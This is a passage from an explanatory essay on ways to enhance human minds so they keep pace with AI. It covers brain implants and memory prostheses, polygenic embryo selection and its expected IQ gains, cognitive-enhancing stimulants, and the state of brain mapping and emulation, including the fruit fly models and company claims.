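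Training the device is also a problem. When a patient tries to move a cursor, researchers know where the target is. But they have no example of what a particular person's neurons would look like if she understood quantum mechanics, because she doesn't understand it yet.

### Memory prostheses

The most direct attempts to improve thinking itself target the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis in eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. The participants saw an image and later had to pick it out from several others.

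Hampson and colleagues first recorded firing in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, and in the next part, CA1. For each participant, they built a model of how CA3 firing predicted CA1 firing when the participant went on to choose correctly. Then, while the participant looked at a new image, they used the model to predict from CA3 activity the CA1 pattern that would go with a correct answer, and stimulated CA1 in that pattern. Performance improved by 37 per cent in the short-term test and by 35 per cent in a test of images seen up to 75 minutes earlier. These gains are relative, so a 37 per cent gain would raise a score of 40 per cent to about 55 per cent.

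The prosthesis strengthened a memory the person was already forming. In 2024 Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues came closer to writing content into memory. They stimulated the brains of 14 people with epilepsy using fixed patterns derived for categories of image, such as animals or tools. Memory changed measurably in about 22 per cent of the combinations of person and category, with nearly twice as many improvements as declines.

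Other groups have found that the timing and location of stimulation matter a great deal. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients without adapting the current to their brain activity, and the patients' memory got worse. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated a different area, the lateral temporal cortex, in 25 patients, and only when software predicted that they would fail to store a word. Recall rose by 15 per cent.

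Hankyung (2026), a Korean magazine, credits American teams with memory gains that reach 50 per cent or more, but the average gains in these published human trials are smaller. All the participants were patients, and many already had poor memories. None of the trials shows that a healthy person would remember more, or that stimulation improves reasoning. Even a 37 per cent gain for everyone would be a one-time improvement.

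### The case for merging

Musk justifies Neuralink partly as a way to keep up with AI. He argues that the average person puts out less than one bit a second, since a day has 86,400 seconds and hardly anyone communicates that many symbols in a day. He thinks talking to a person would be like talking to a tree for a machine that handles trillions of bits a second. A much faster connection, in his view, could keep people involved in what AI does. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he predicted rates of 100 or 1,000 bits a second in the coming years and perhaps a million within five years.

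Neuralink would have to double its record of 11.32 bits a second about every two months to reach a million bits a second by mid-2029. Musk's latest and much more modest forecast, from October 2026, is that Neuralink's implant will outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that humans and superhuman AI would come into conflict if they were two species that both wanted to dominate, and that a merger was probably the best outcome. He and OpenAI have since invested in Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in its first funding round. The company grew out of research on ultrasound, which can measure blood flow in the brain. Active neurons receive more blood, so the flow shows roughly where the brain is working. Ultrasound could cover far more of the brain than electrodes, but blood flow takes a second or more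 to respond, which makes it a poor way to transmit rapid commands. Merge Labs has not said publicly what its device will be for.

Others share the goal. Pugnet (2026) argues in *Phase Lock* that controlling AI from outside, as opposed to integrating it with human minds, will work for only a few years. He also hopes that brain recordings could teach AI what people want more directly than their words and actions do. Kurzweil has joined Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would read and stimulate neurons from inside the brain. The headset Subsense showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

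### Why not use a screen?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in If Anyone Builds It that a screen is already a device for sending information from the internet into the brain. The visual cortex absorbs written words very well. To beat reading, an implant would have to correctly connect new information to the person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing the brain's "data format". Keyboards, mice and steering wheels are similarly hard to beat for output.

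The measurements so far support them on output. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports that the company's implant can transmit more than 200 bits a second. The company measured this in sheep, using their brain activity to identify the sounds they were hearing, and cautions that the result does not carry over directly to other uses. But it suggests that electrodes can already carry far more than the roughly 10 bits a second that people seem able to choose, in which case adding capacity to the connection will not help much.

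Sending information into the brain may require less understanding of it than Yudkowsky and Soares think. Engineers built speech decoders without first working out how the brain represents speech, because the software learned from examples. People with cochlear implants learn to understand a signal that no brain had received before. Different brains may also have enough in common for software trained on one to help with another. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink transferred a model from one participant to another, kept 99 per cent of it unchanged, and got better results than with the second participant's usual decoder.

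That was a single transfer involving cursor movements. For abstract knowledge, researchers would still lack examples to learn from. If the user instead had to learn to interpret the signal, as cochlear implant users do, it is unclear why that would be quicker than reading.

The most convincing answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is to use brain-computer interfaces for directing AI instead of loading knowledge into the brain. A keyboard transmits only what a person has decided to type, but her brain may register surprise or doubt before she acts. In a 2017 experiment, Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues asked volunteers to watch a robot sort objects. Software used scalp electrodes to detect when they noticed a mistake, and the robot changed its choice. Detection was far from reliable, but the volunteers didn't have to press or say anything. If detection worked well, a supervisor could correct AI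 as soon as something looked wrong, which might matter more than increasing the total amount of information she can send per second.

But this would help only with mistakes she notices. If an AI system writes a plan faster than she can read it, her brain has no reaction to the unread part for an implant to detect. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant in Neuralink's speech trial who can already use his implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. This could give him back a great deal of independence, but a healthy person can give the same commands by speaking.

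Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a working implant would not be enough, because an AI could absorb experiences ten thousand times faster than an enhanced human and control a million computers while the human controlled ten. They add that a partial understanding of the brain's data format might help AI researchers before it helped anyone build an implant. The first argument is a strong reason to doubt that enhanced humans could match AI's level or rate, but it is weaker if the aim is only to stay in charge.

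### Implants for healthy people

Healthy people would also need a reason to accept brain surgery. Will Biederman, who helped develop a chip that Neuralink licensed for its early implants, now runs Bridge Neurotech, which is building a wearable ultrasound device. He told reporters that hardly anyone wants a hole in the head, and that because surgery is risky, an implant has to be very safe and offer a large benefit. He is promoting a rival product, but a paralysed person who may regain speech clearly has more to gain from surgery than someone who wants to save time typing.

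Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, discuss invasive implants for this second group. They raise concerns about privacy, autonomy and inequality, and conclude that such devices force people to ask who they are and who they ought to be. The concern about autonomy matters for keeping pace with AI. An implant that reads a person's doubts could help her direct an AI system, but one that can also stimulate her brain could weaken those doubts. If her employer or the AI's developer controlled the software, she might feel in charge while having less control over the system than someone using a keyboard.

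## Genetic selection and drugs for higher intelligence

An implant has to work with the brain its user already has, whereas embryo selection influences which embryo becomes a person. It requires little beyond ordinary fertility treatment, and *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that prospective parents can already pay companies to rank their embryos.

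### Picking the highest score

In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, usually get several embryos and transfer one to the womb. For embryo selection, the laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. To calculate each embryo's polygenic score, it counts the copies (0, 1 or 2) of each of many thousands of genetic variants, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from studies that compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults. Parents who care most about intelligence can ask for the embryo with the highest score.

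Their average gain over choosing at random depends on the number of embryos, *n*, and on *r*², the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains among people in general:

gain = *E*(*n*) × √(*r*²/2) × 15

*E*(*n*) is the average highest value in *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is about 1.54 for ten draws. Multiplying by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, converts the result into IQ points. The formula halves *r*² because the embryos are siblings. Their parents' average score, which they all share, accounts for half of the variance in the population, so the parents can choose only within the other half.

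With ten embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × √0.025 × 15, or about 3.7 points. A perfect score would capture all the additive genetic variation, the part due to variants whose effects add up. If that is half of all the variation in IQ, the gain is 1.54 × √0.25 × 15, or about 11.5 points, the figure Shulman and Bostrom calculated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014).

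| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 19% | Perfect additive score (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos help less and less, because a new one matters only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones. The eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of doing that, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

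Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of calculation in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* by randomly pairing the DNA of 919 young Greek men and simulating each pair's offspring. With a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance, the best of ten embryos was about 3 IQ points above the average, and the best of five about 2.5. The formula gives 3.4 and 2.6, so it predicts the average gain fairly well.

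The prediction is a poor guide to any one child's IQ. By Karavani and colleagues' method, a selected child's IQ could be about 29 points above or below the prediction, almost as wide a range as without selection. They also studied families with up to 20 grown children, using a genetic score for height that explained about five times as much variance as the one for IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

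### What the companies claim

In September 2026 the American startup Nucleus Genomics announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. But parents who don't use the test pick at random, so the gain from using it should be measured against an average embryo. The company's own paper puts that gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The formula for the expected gain gives the same figures if, as Nucleus says, its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings.

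Nucleus arrived at 19 per cent after correcting for an unreliable test. The volunteers whose siblings it compared had taken a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, on which the same person can score quite differently on two occasions. This noise makes the connection between genes and ability look weaker than it is. The correction is legitimate in principle, but it makes a big difference. Herasight, a competitor, reports a correlation of 0.355 between its score and siblings' results on the same test, and 0.456 after correction. By the formula, the correction raises the gain with ten embryos from 5.8 points to 7.4. Herasight treats the details of its method as a trade secret, so outsiders can't fully check its predictions.

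A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that selecting from ten embryos would raise IQ by at most about 6 points. It compares this with the average difference of 8 points when one person takes an IQ test twice. No family could therefore tell whether selection had worked, but the gain could still be real, since measurement errors would average out over thousands of children. Critics and companies differ by only a point or two on the average gain, but they disagree much more about what a company may promise a couple.

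Nucleus advertised in the New York subway in 2025 that "IQ is 50% genetic". That figure describes differences across a population. Parents choosing among their own embryos can select on only half of the genetic variation, and only on the part of that half that the polygenic score detects. A week before the September announcement, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* still listed intelligence among the company's predictions in December 2026. The main American professional body for fertility doctors had concluded a year earlier that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

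### From ten embryos to one birth

Genetic scores are less accurate at predicting differences between siblings than between unrelated people. Well-educated parents pass on their genes and also provide a home full of books, so a study of unrelated people can credit a variant with an effect that comes from the home. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* adds that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, which biases the studies in the same way. Siblings share all these influences, so the part of a score that reflects them doesn't help anyone choose between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore argues that companies have to test their scores on siblings. Herasight's correlation fell from 0.406 among unrelated people to 0.355 between siblings, a smaller loss than many critics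 expected, and the company gains above already account for it.

Those gains also assume European ancestry, because most people in the underlying studies have it. Herasight's score kept an estimated 66 per cent of its strength among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, although the East Asian group had only 136 people. The gain shrinks in proportion, from 7.4 points to 4.9 and 4.4 respectively.

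The biggest losses come from IVF itself. A typical cycle produces about five viable embryos, many of which never lead to a birth. Suppose a couple has five embryos, a score that explains 19 per cent of the variance, and a 50 per cent chance of a birth from each transfer. If the best embryo fails, they try the second best, and so on. Their expected gain, if they have a child, falls from 5.4 points to 3.0. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern modelled all the stages at which two real groups of IVF patients lost eggs, embryos and pregnancies. With ten embryos and the best score of 2016, a nominal gain of about 3 points fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Young, fertile couples would lose less.

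In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight explains that most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, since one with a slightly lower score may have a much lower risk of a serious disease.

All of these figures come from models or from adults. According to *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, polygenic screening is still experimental and has produced few clinical results. The first birth after such screening was in 2020, so no one can yet compare the adult intelligence of selected children with the predictions.

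### Proposals for much larger gains

Better scores would help, but Karavani and colleagues point out that quadrupling the variance a score explains only doubles the gain. To get far beyond 11.5 points, parents would need many more embryos. Doctors cannot safely collect hundreds of eggs from one woman, so a laboratory would have to grow them, either from immature eggs or from skin cells turned back into stem cells. Choosing from 500 embryos with a score that explains 19 per cent of the variance would give a gain of about 14 points. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but nobody has announced a human birth from such an egg.

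A laboratory that could make both eggs and sperm this way could also repeat the selection. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* traces the current form of this idea to Carl Shulman in 2009. The laboratory would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and start again. Each round would be equivalent to a human generation of selection, without the wait for children to grow up. At 7 points a round, ten rounds would add 70 points.

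The real total would probably be lower, because selection gradually uses up the variation it depends on. Many variants in a polygenic score are also just markers near the DNA that affects intelligence, and each round of reproduction separates some markers from that DNA. No one knows whether effects measured in ordinary people still add up in someone whose score is far higher than that of anyone alive. Gwern guesses that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, and notes that the resulting children might have little genetic connection to the parents who raised them.

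How important genetic selection could be depends largely on this missing step. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years, although the effect could build up over generations. They thought very large changes were possible if eggs and sperm could be made from stem cells.

Gene editing would change variants directly instead of relying on chance to combine them. In a simplified model, 10,000 equally common variants have equal effects and together account for half the variance in IQ. Replacing one copy of a worse variant with a better one would then add about 0.15 points, so 100 correct edits would add 15. But researchers mostly don't know which variants cause the differences and which are only markers, and editing a marker does nothing. Each cut also risks damage elsewhere in the DNA. Anomaly, whose company sells the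 alternative, embryo testing, told SynBioBeta in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

Writing a whole genome from scratch would avoid the need to find the right edits, since a laboratory could use the favourable version of every variant and its neighbours. Gwern estimated that synthesising a genome would cost about $1 billion and thought the method was decades away.

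### A few very able people

Advocates argue that a small number of exceptional people produce a large share of scientific advances, so adding to that number could matter even if average intelligence barely rose. Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of argument when they hope that smarter humans might find a way out of the danger from AI.

Because IQ is normally distributed, a small rise in a group's average greatly increases its share of very high scorers, which helps the advocates' case. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. In a group with an average of 107 instead of 100 and the same spread, it is about 1 in 177. But if only one birth in a hundred came from that group, the number of people above 145 in the whole population would rise by 3 per cent. If the same one in a hundred gained 30 points, the number would more than double, while the population's average would rise by 0.3 points.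 Today's embryo selection is therefore far too weak and too rare for the advocates' purpose, and their case depends on techniques that don't exist yet.

It also depends on very high test scores leading to important work. Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2005) followed Americans who had scored in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability at 13. Within that group, those in the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. This is good evidence that ability continues to matter at the top, but it doesn't show that a few hundred such people could outdo the networks of ordinary researchers who, on Muthukrishna and Henrich's account, produce most inventions. They would also need about two decades to grow up.

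### Safety, inequality and consent

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so choosing embryos for intelligence could also raise the risk of a disorder. Earlier research linked variants associated with intelligence to autism and anorexia. Herasight looked for such side effects in American children and found mostly favourable associations, such as fewer symptoms of attention disorders. But it compared children from unrelated families at age nine or ten, so its results can't rule out harm to a selected child later in life. Iterated selection is much more worrying, because errors could build up over many rounds in a laboratory and no one could fully test the result before a child was born.

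Money and ancestry would both affect who benefits. *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*, an advocate's guide, estimates the cost at $30,000 to $100,000, for a claimed 3 to 8 IQ points. If rich parents bought the much larger gains of mass selection, their children would start with an advantage that schools could hardly offset. Gwern expects that if only today's IVF patients used mass selection for intelligence, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. He mentions this to show how powerful the technique is, but it is also the strongest objection to it.

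No child consents to her genes, whether or not her parents selected them. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents ought to choose, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. A selected child would find it hard to claim that selection harmed her, because without it her parents would have had a different child. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Editing, however, changes an embryo that might have become a child anyway, and that child could reasonably complain about a botched edit. A selected child could still complain about how her parents behave afterwards. If they paid for a high score, she may grow up under expectations that the score cannot justify, because its error is almost 30 points either way.

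### Stimulants

An adult can consent to a drug and stop taking it. The two best-studied candidates are methylphenidate (sold under names such as Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, and modafinil, which they prescribe for excessive sleepiness. Methylphenidate raises levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites an early meta-analysis by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues that found a large effect, 1.4 standard deviations, for methylphenidate in healthy people. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* explains that the improvement was in memory, and that the analysis found no significant effect on attention or on executive function, which includes planning and self-control.

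Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) later pooled a larger set of placebo-controlled trials and found much smaller effects:

| Drug | Average effect in healthy adults | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 standard deviations | recall 0.43, sustained attention 0.42 |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | updating of memory 0.28 |
| Amphetamine | no significant effect | |

An effect of 0.21 would take an average person to about the 58th percentile until the drug wore off. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine improve learning mainly when researchers test it after a delay, which suggests the drugs help the brain store memories. That might help a student before an exam. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes the drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or training. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* noted in 2014 that there were no long-term studies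 of either drug for this use, and methylphenidate can be addictive.

Complex tasks give the most relevant evidence for keeping pace with AI, and on these the drugs seem to make people more thorough rather than faster. Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017) gave 39 chess players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo and had them play more than 3,000 timed games against a computer. On the stimulants, the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded those games, players did better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) asked 40 volunteers to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack, a puzzle that quickly gets harder as items are added. On methylphenidate, modafinil or amphetamine, the volunteers spent more time and tried more combinations, but their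 solutions were worse.

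## Scanning a brain and making it run on a computer

Implants, embryo selection and drugs all leave people with biological brains, which are slow and nobody can copy. Supporters of uploading hope to escape both limits by running human minds on computers. Engineers would first have to reproduce how a particular person's brain works, which they have not yet done for any animal, even a worm with 302 neurons.

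### The same workings, not just the same behaviour

A computer model can behave like a person without working as her brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write in her style and repeat her opinions, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it will probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either recall the holiday or find no memory of it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the diary model is only a simulation, because it produces similar outputs by different means.

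A diary also contains far too little information to reconstruct its author's brain. At about one bit per character, a million-word diary holds about 5 million bits. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for a century would take in more than 6,000 times as much.

Specialists don't always use the words consistently. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says that language models aren't brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's, but he told the Allen Institute in Seattle that in a sense they are. The web summary of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets a minimum standard for an emulation. The model has to include nearly all the brain's neurons and connect them according to an accurate map of the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. It also has to distinguish cell types and run on the timescale at which neurons fire.

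This minimum doesn't require the model to learn. Schons thinks a viable emulation would also need learning, hormones and some of the brain's other cells, and he says no existing model has everything on his list.

### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Ideally, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal so they can later tune and test the computer model. They then kill the animal and soak its brain in chemicals that preserve its structure. A machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an electron microscope photographs each slice. Software aligns the images and traces every branch of every neuron from one slice to the next. Uploading a person this way would destroy their brain.

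John White and colleagues published the first such map, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not do the tracing, so they coloured in neurons by hand on printed photographs. AI now does most of the tracing. For a 2026 map of a male fruit fly, researchers also used generative AI to fill the small gaps between blocks of tissue, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, so a little of that map is an educated guess.

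Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons into one. People then have to find and correct these errors. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take more than 40 hours for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

The map also has to show what each synapse does. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. Electron microscope images are grey and contain little chemical information, so for the fly, software uses each synapse's appearance to predict which chemical messenger it releases.

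Expansion microscopy is another way to get this information. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies and swell it to as much as 20 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can't resolve details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but after a 20-fold expansion, 200 nanometres in the swollen tissue correspond to 10 in the original brain. Researchers can also stain particular proteins in different colours, which helps them distinguish different kinds of synapse.

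At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ tiny cubes. Storing two bytes for each takes 2,000 terabytes, so the amount of data depends directly on the size of the brain:

| | Neurons | Synapses | Volume in mm³ | Images in terabytes | Cost of a wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 (whole body) | at least 4 | about $5 million |
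| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 0.04 | 80 | about $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 | about 1 million | $7–21 billion in 2023, now perhaps $100 million |
| Human | 86 billion | roughly 100 trillion | 1–1.5 million | 2–2.8 billion | about $100 billion |

The worm and fly costs are the number of neurons multiplied by a cost per neuron, which fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. The mouse and human costs are projections, because nobody has mapped either brain.

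### The falling price of a mouse brain

In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95 per cent of the total. Schons found brain emulation absurd when he read the report, but he now thinks researchers could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

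He bases this on three advances. The first is Google's tracing software PATHFINDER, which learned from thousands of human-checked neurons and rejects joins that would give a neuron an implausible shape. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The second is a method from the nonprofit E11 Bio that labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so software can recognise pieces of the same cell even when they are far apart. An earlier method for flies used 15 labels, each present or absent, which gives 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 combinations. The third is expansion microscopy, which lets researchers use cheaper light microscopes instead of electron microscopes.

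PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost down to the projected $100 million. Dividing the Wellcome estimate for proofreading by 80 leaves $90–260 million, and electron microscopy would bring the total to about $290–560 million. Reaching $100 million would therefore also require cheaper imaging and probably the protein labels, with all three methods working together across a whole mouse brain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, once someone has paid for the microscopes. He also puts the current cost of proofreading in rodents at $1,000 per neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a mouse. The price has clearly fallen a long way, but both the starting point and the current figure are uncertain.

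No one had published a complete map of a mouse brain by September 2026, when Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called the map of the male fly the largest to date. The most complete map of any part of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is 0.2 per cent of the brain's volume and contains about 120,000 neurons. The US National Institutes of Health is funding an attempt to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

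A human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger than a mouse's. If 20 electron microscopes can scan a mouse brain in five years, scanning a human brain in the same time would take about 57,000. Schons multiplies the cost of the mouse map by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. His optimistic budget for a complete human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, which depends on prices falling further. He warns that the true cost could easily be ten times higher. In the largest human sample so far, about one cubic millimetre, researchers have identified some 16,000 neurons and fully checked 104.

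### Making the fly's wiring run

A wiring diagram does nothing until someone adds rules for how its neurons respond. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) did this for the fruit fly with the simplest rule that still produces firing. Let *V* be a neuron's voltage above its resting level. In simplified form, it leaks away at a rate set by a time constant *τ*:

d*V*/d*t* = −*V*/*τ*

Whenever another neuron that connects to it fires, *V* changes by

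*w* × *s* × *n*

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, *s* is +1 if they are excitatory and −1 if they are inhibitory, and *w* is the effect of a single synapse. If *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero.

Suppose *w* is 0.3 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts. If three excitatory neurons with ten synapses each fire at almost the same moment, *V* rises to 9 millivolts and the neuron fires. If an inhibitory neuron with ten synapses fires as well, *V* reaches only 6 millivolts and the neuron does not fire.

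Researchers had measured *n* by counting synapses in one female fly, and software had predicted *s* from the images. Shiu and colleagues used the same threshold and time constant for every neuron because nobody can measure them in each cell. They also used the same *w* for every synapse, and chose its value to match what was already known about how flies feed. They treated neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory neurons, although these chemicals can also change how whole circuits behave.

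They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread through the network to MN9, a neuron that makes a real fly extend its proboscis when the fly touches something sweet. The model also predicted which neurons in between would be active and which would trigger feeding without any sugar. The researchers tested some of these predictions by using light to switch on the same neurons in living flies. The Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions the researchers could check were correct, or 84 per cent excluding the experiments that used light.

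This is an impressive result for a model with only one tuned number, and good evidence that wiring alone can explain a lot about some circuits. But the predictions cover only two activities, feeding and cleaning the antennae. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model doesn't fly, socialise, learn or sing.

### A walking fly and a digital sphinx

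In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell and extends its proboscis to eat. Eon said it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company had combined the existing wiring map with Shiu's model, another group's model of the fly's visual system and an open-source virtual body. Its own contribution was to connect these parts in a loop, so that the body's sensors stimulate the brain model, the brain model's output moves the body, and the movement changes what the sensors detect.

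The weak point is the connection between the brain and the legs. The map Eon used covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs, and nobody had scanned the muscles. Eon's engineers had to design and partly train a conversion from neural activity to forces on the joints. A viewer can't tell how much of the walking comes from the fly's wiring and how much from the conversion.

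A reviewer for The Verge complained that Eon had provided no scientific paper, description of methods or independent check. By mid-October 2026, Eon still had no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system. Its announcements gave a figure of 95 per cent, which some reports took for the accuracy of the emulation, but the figure does not appear in Shiu's paper. Shiu is now Eon's chief engineer and holds shares in the company, which gives him a financial interest in the field's success. He is also one of the five people who wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, the field's main reference work.

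Less than three weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that lifelike walking is weak evidence of brain emulation. They connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to the same kind of virtual fly body, and trained a small network to turn the worm's output into the leg movements of real flies. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked convincingly on six legs, although a fly uses more neurons to control its legs than the worm has in total. The group concluded that a model is not an emulation unless its parts keep their biological meaning.

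Shiu's experiments tested predictions about particular neurons in living flies, so the sphinx doesn't undermine them. Nor does it undermine the work of Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), who kept the measured wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown properties of the neurons until the model could detect motion in film clips. The model's predictions of how individual types of neuron respond agreed with about 25 independent studies that it had not been trained on. The wiring map greatly reduced the number of possible answers, though it did not determine the answer by itself.

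Google and the Janelia Research Campus have since filled part of Eon's gap. Their map, published in *Cell* in September 2026, covers about 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. Making it took human experts as well as AI, and it still leaves out the muscles. Reports differ on the number of connections. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives about 125 million, whereas International Business Times Australia gives more than 300 million.

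Within days, a programmer named Alex Wormuth had connected a simulation of this network to the video game *Doom*. He fed the brightness and colours on the screen to the fly's visual neurons and used the resulting activity to move, turn and shoot. But he chose which neurons triggered each command, including shooting, for which flies have no dedicated neuron.

### Bigger brains, rougher wiring

Models of larger brains include many more neurons but rely on much less measured wiring. Researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku for the SC25 supercomputing conference in November 2025. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the model had nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions.

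The researchers had real data on neuron types and on which regions connect to which. But nobody has mapped the individual synapses of a mouse cortex, so they had to generate the detailed wiring from general patterns. The model may be useful for studying how a seizure spreads, for example, which depends on how large groups of neurons behave, but it can't contain what any particular mouse had learned. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model and also helped write the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, called it "a technical milestone", a fair description because the main achievement was running such a large model.

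In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China had run a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons, so hardly any of the model's wiring comes from observing them. Each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. Even so, the model ran at 1/120 of a brain's speed on 14,000 graphics processors.

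A new project at Stanford University leaves out individual neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions that test their memory and describe what they experienced, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). The researchers will use a powerful MRI scanner to locate brain activity and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields to time it.

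A model trained on this data might predict how a person's brain will respond to a film, and it could help doctors choose treatments for brain disorders. But neither kind of recording can pick out single neurons or their connections. If the model succeeds, it will simulate the person in the same sense as the language model trained on a diary, though from much richer data, and it will be further from an upload than the term "digital twin" suggests.

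### Learning rules

Even a perfect wiring diagram wouldn't show how a brain's synapses change as a person learns. Some get stronger, others get weaker, and some appear or disappear. Most brain models keep the strength of each synapse fixed while they run. Such a model can react to sugar, but it can't learn that a certain smell means sugar is nearby. A human upload with fixed synapses might hold a short conversation, but it would form no lasting memories of it. It could never learn anything new, so it wouldn't help anyone keep pace with AI.

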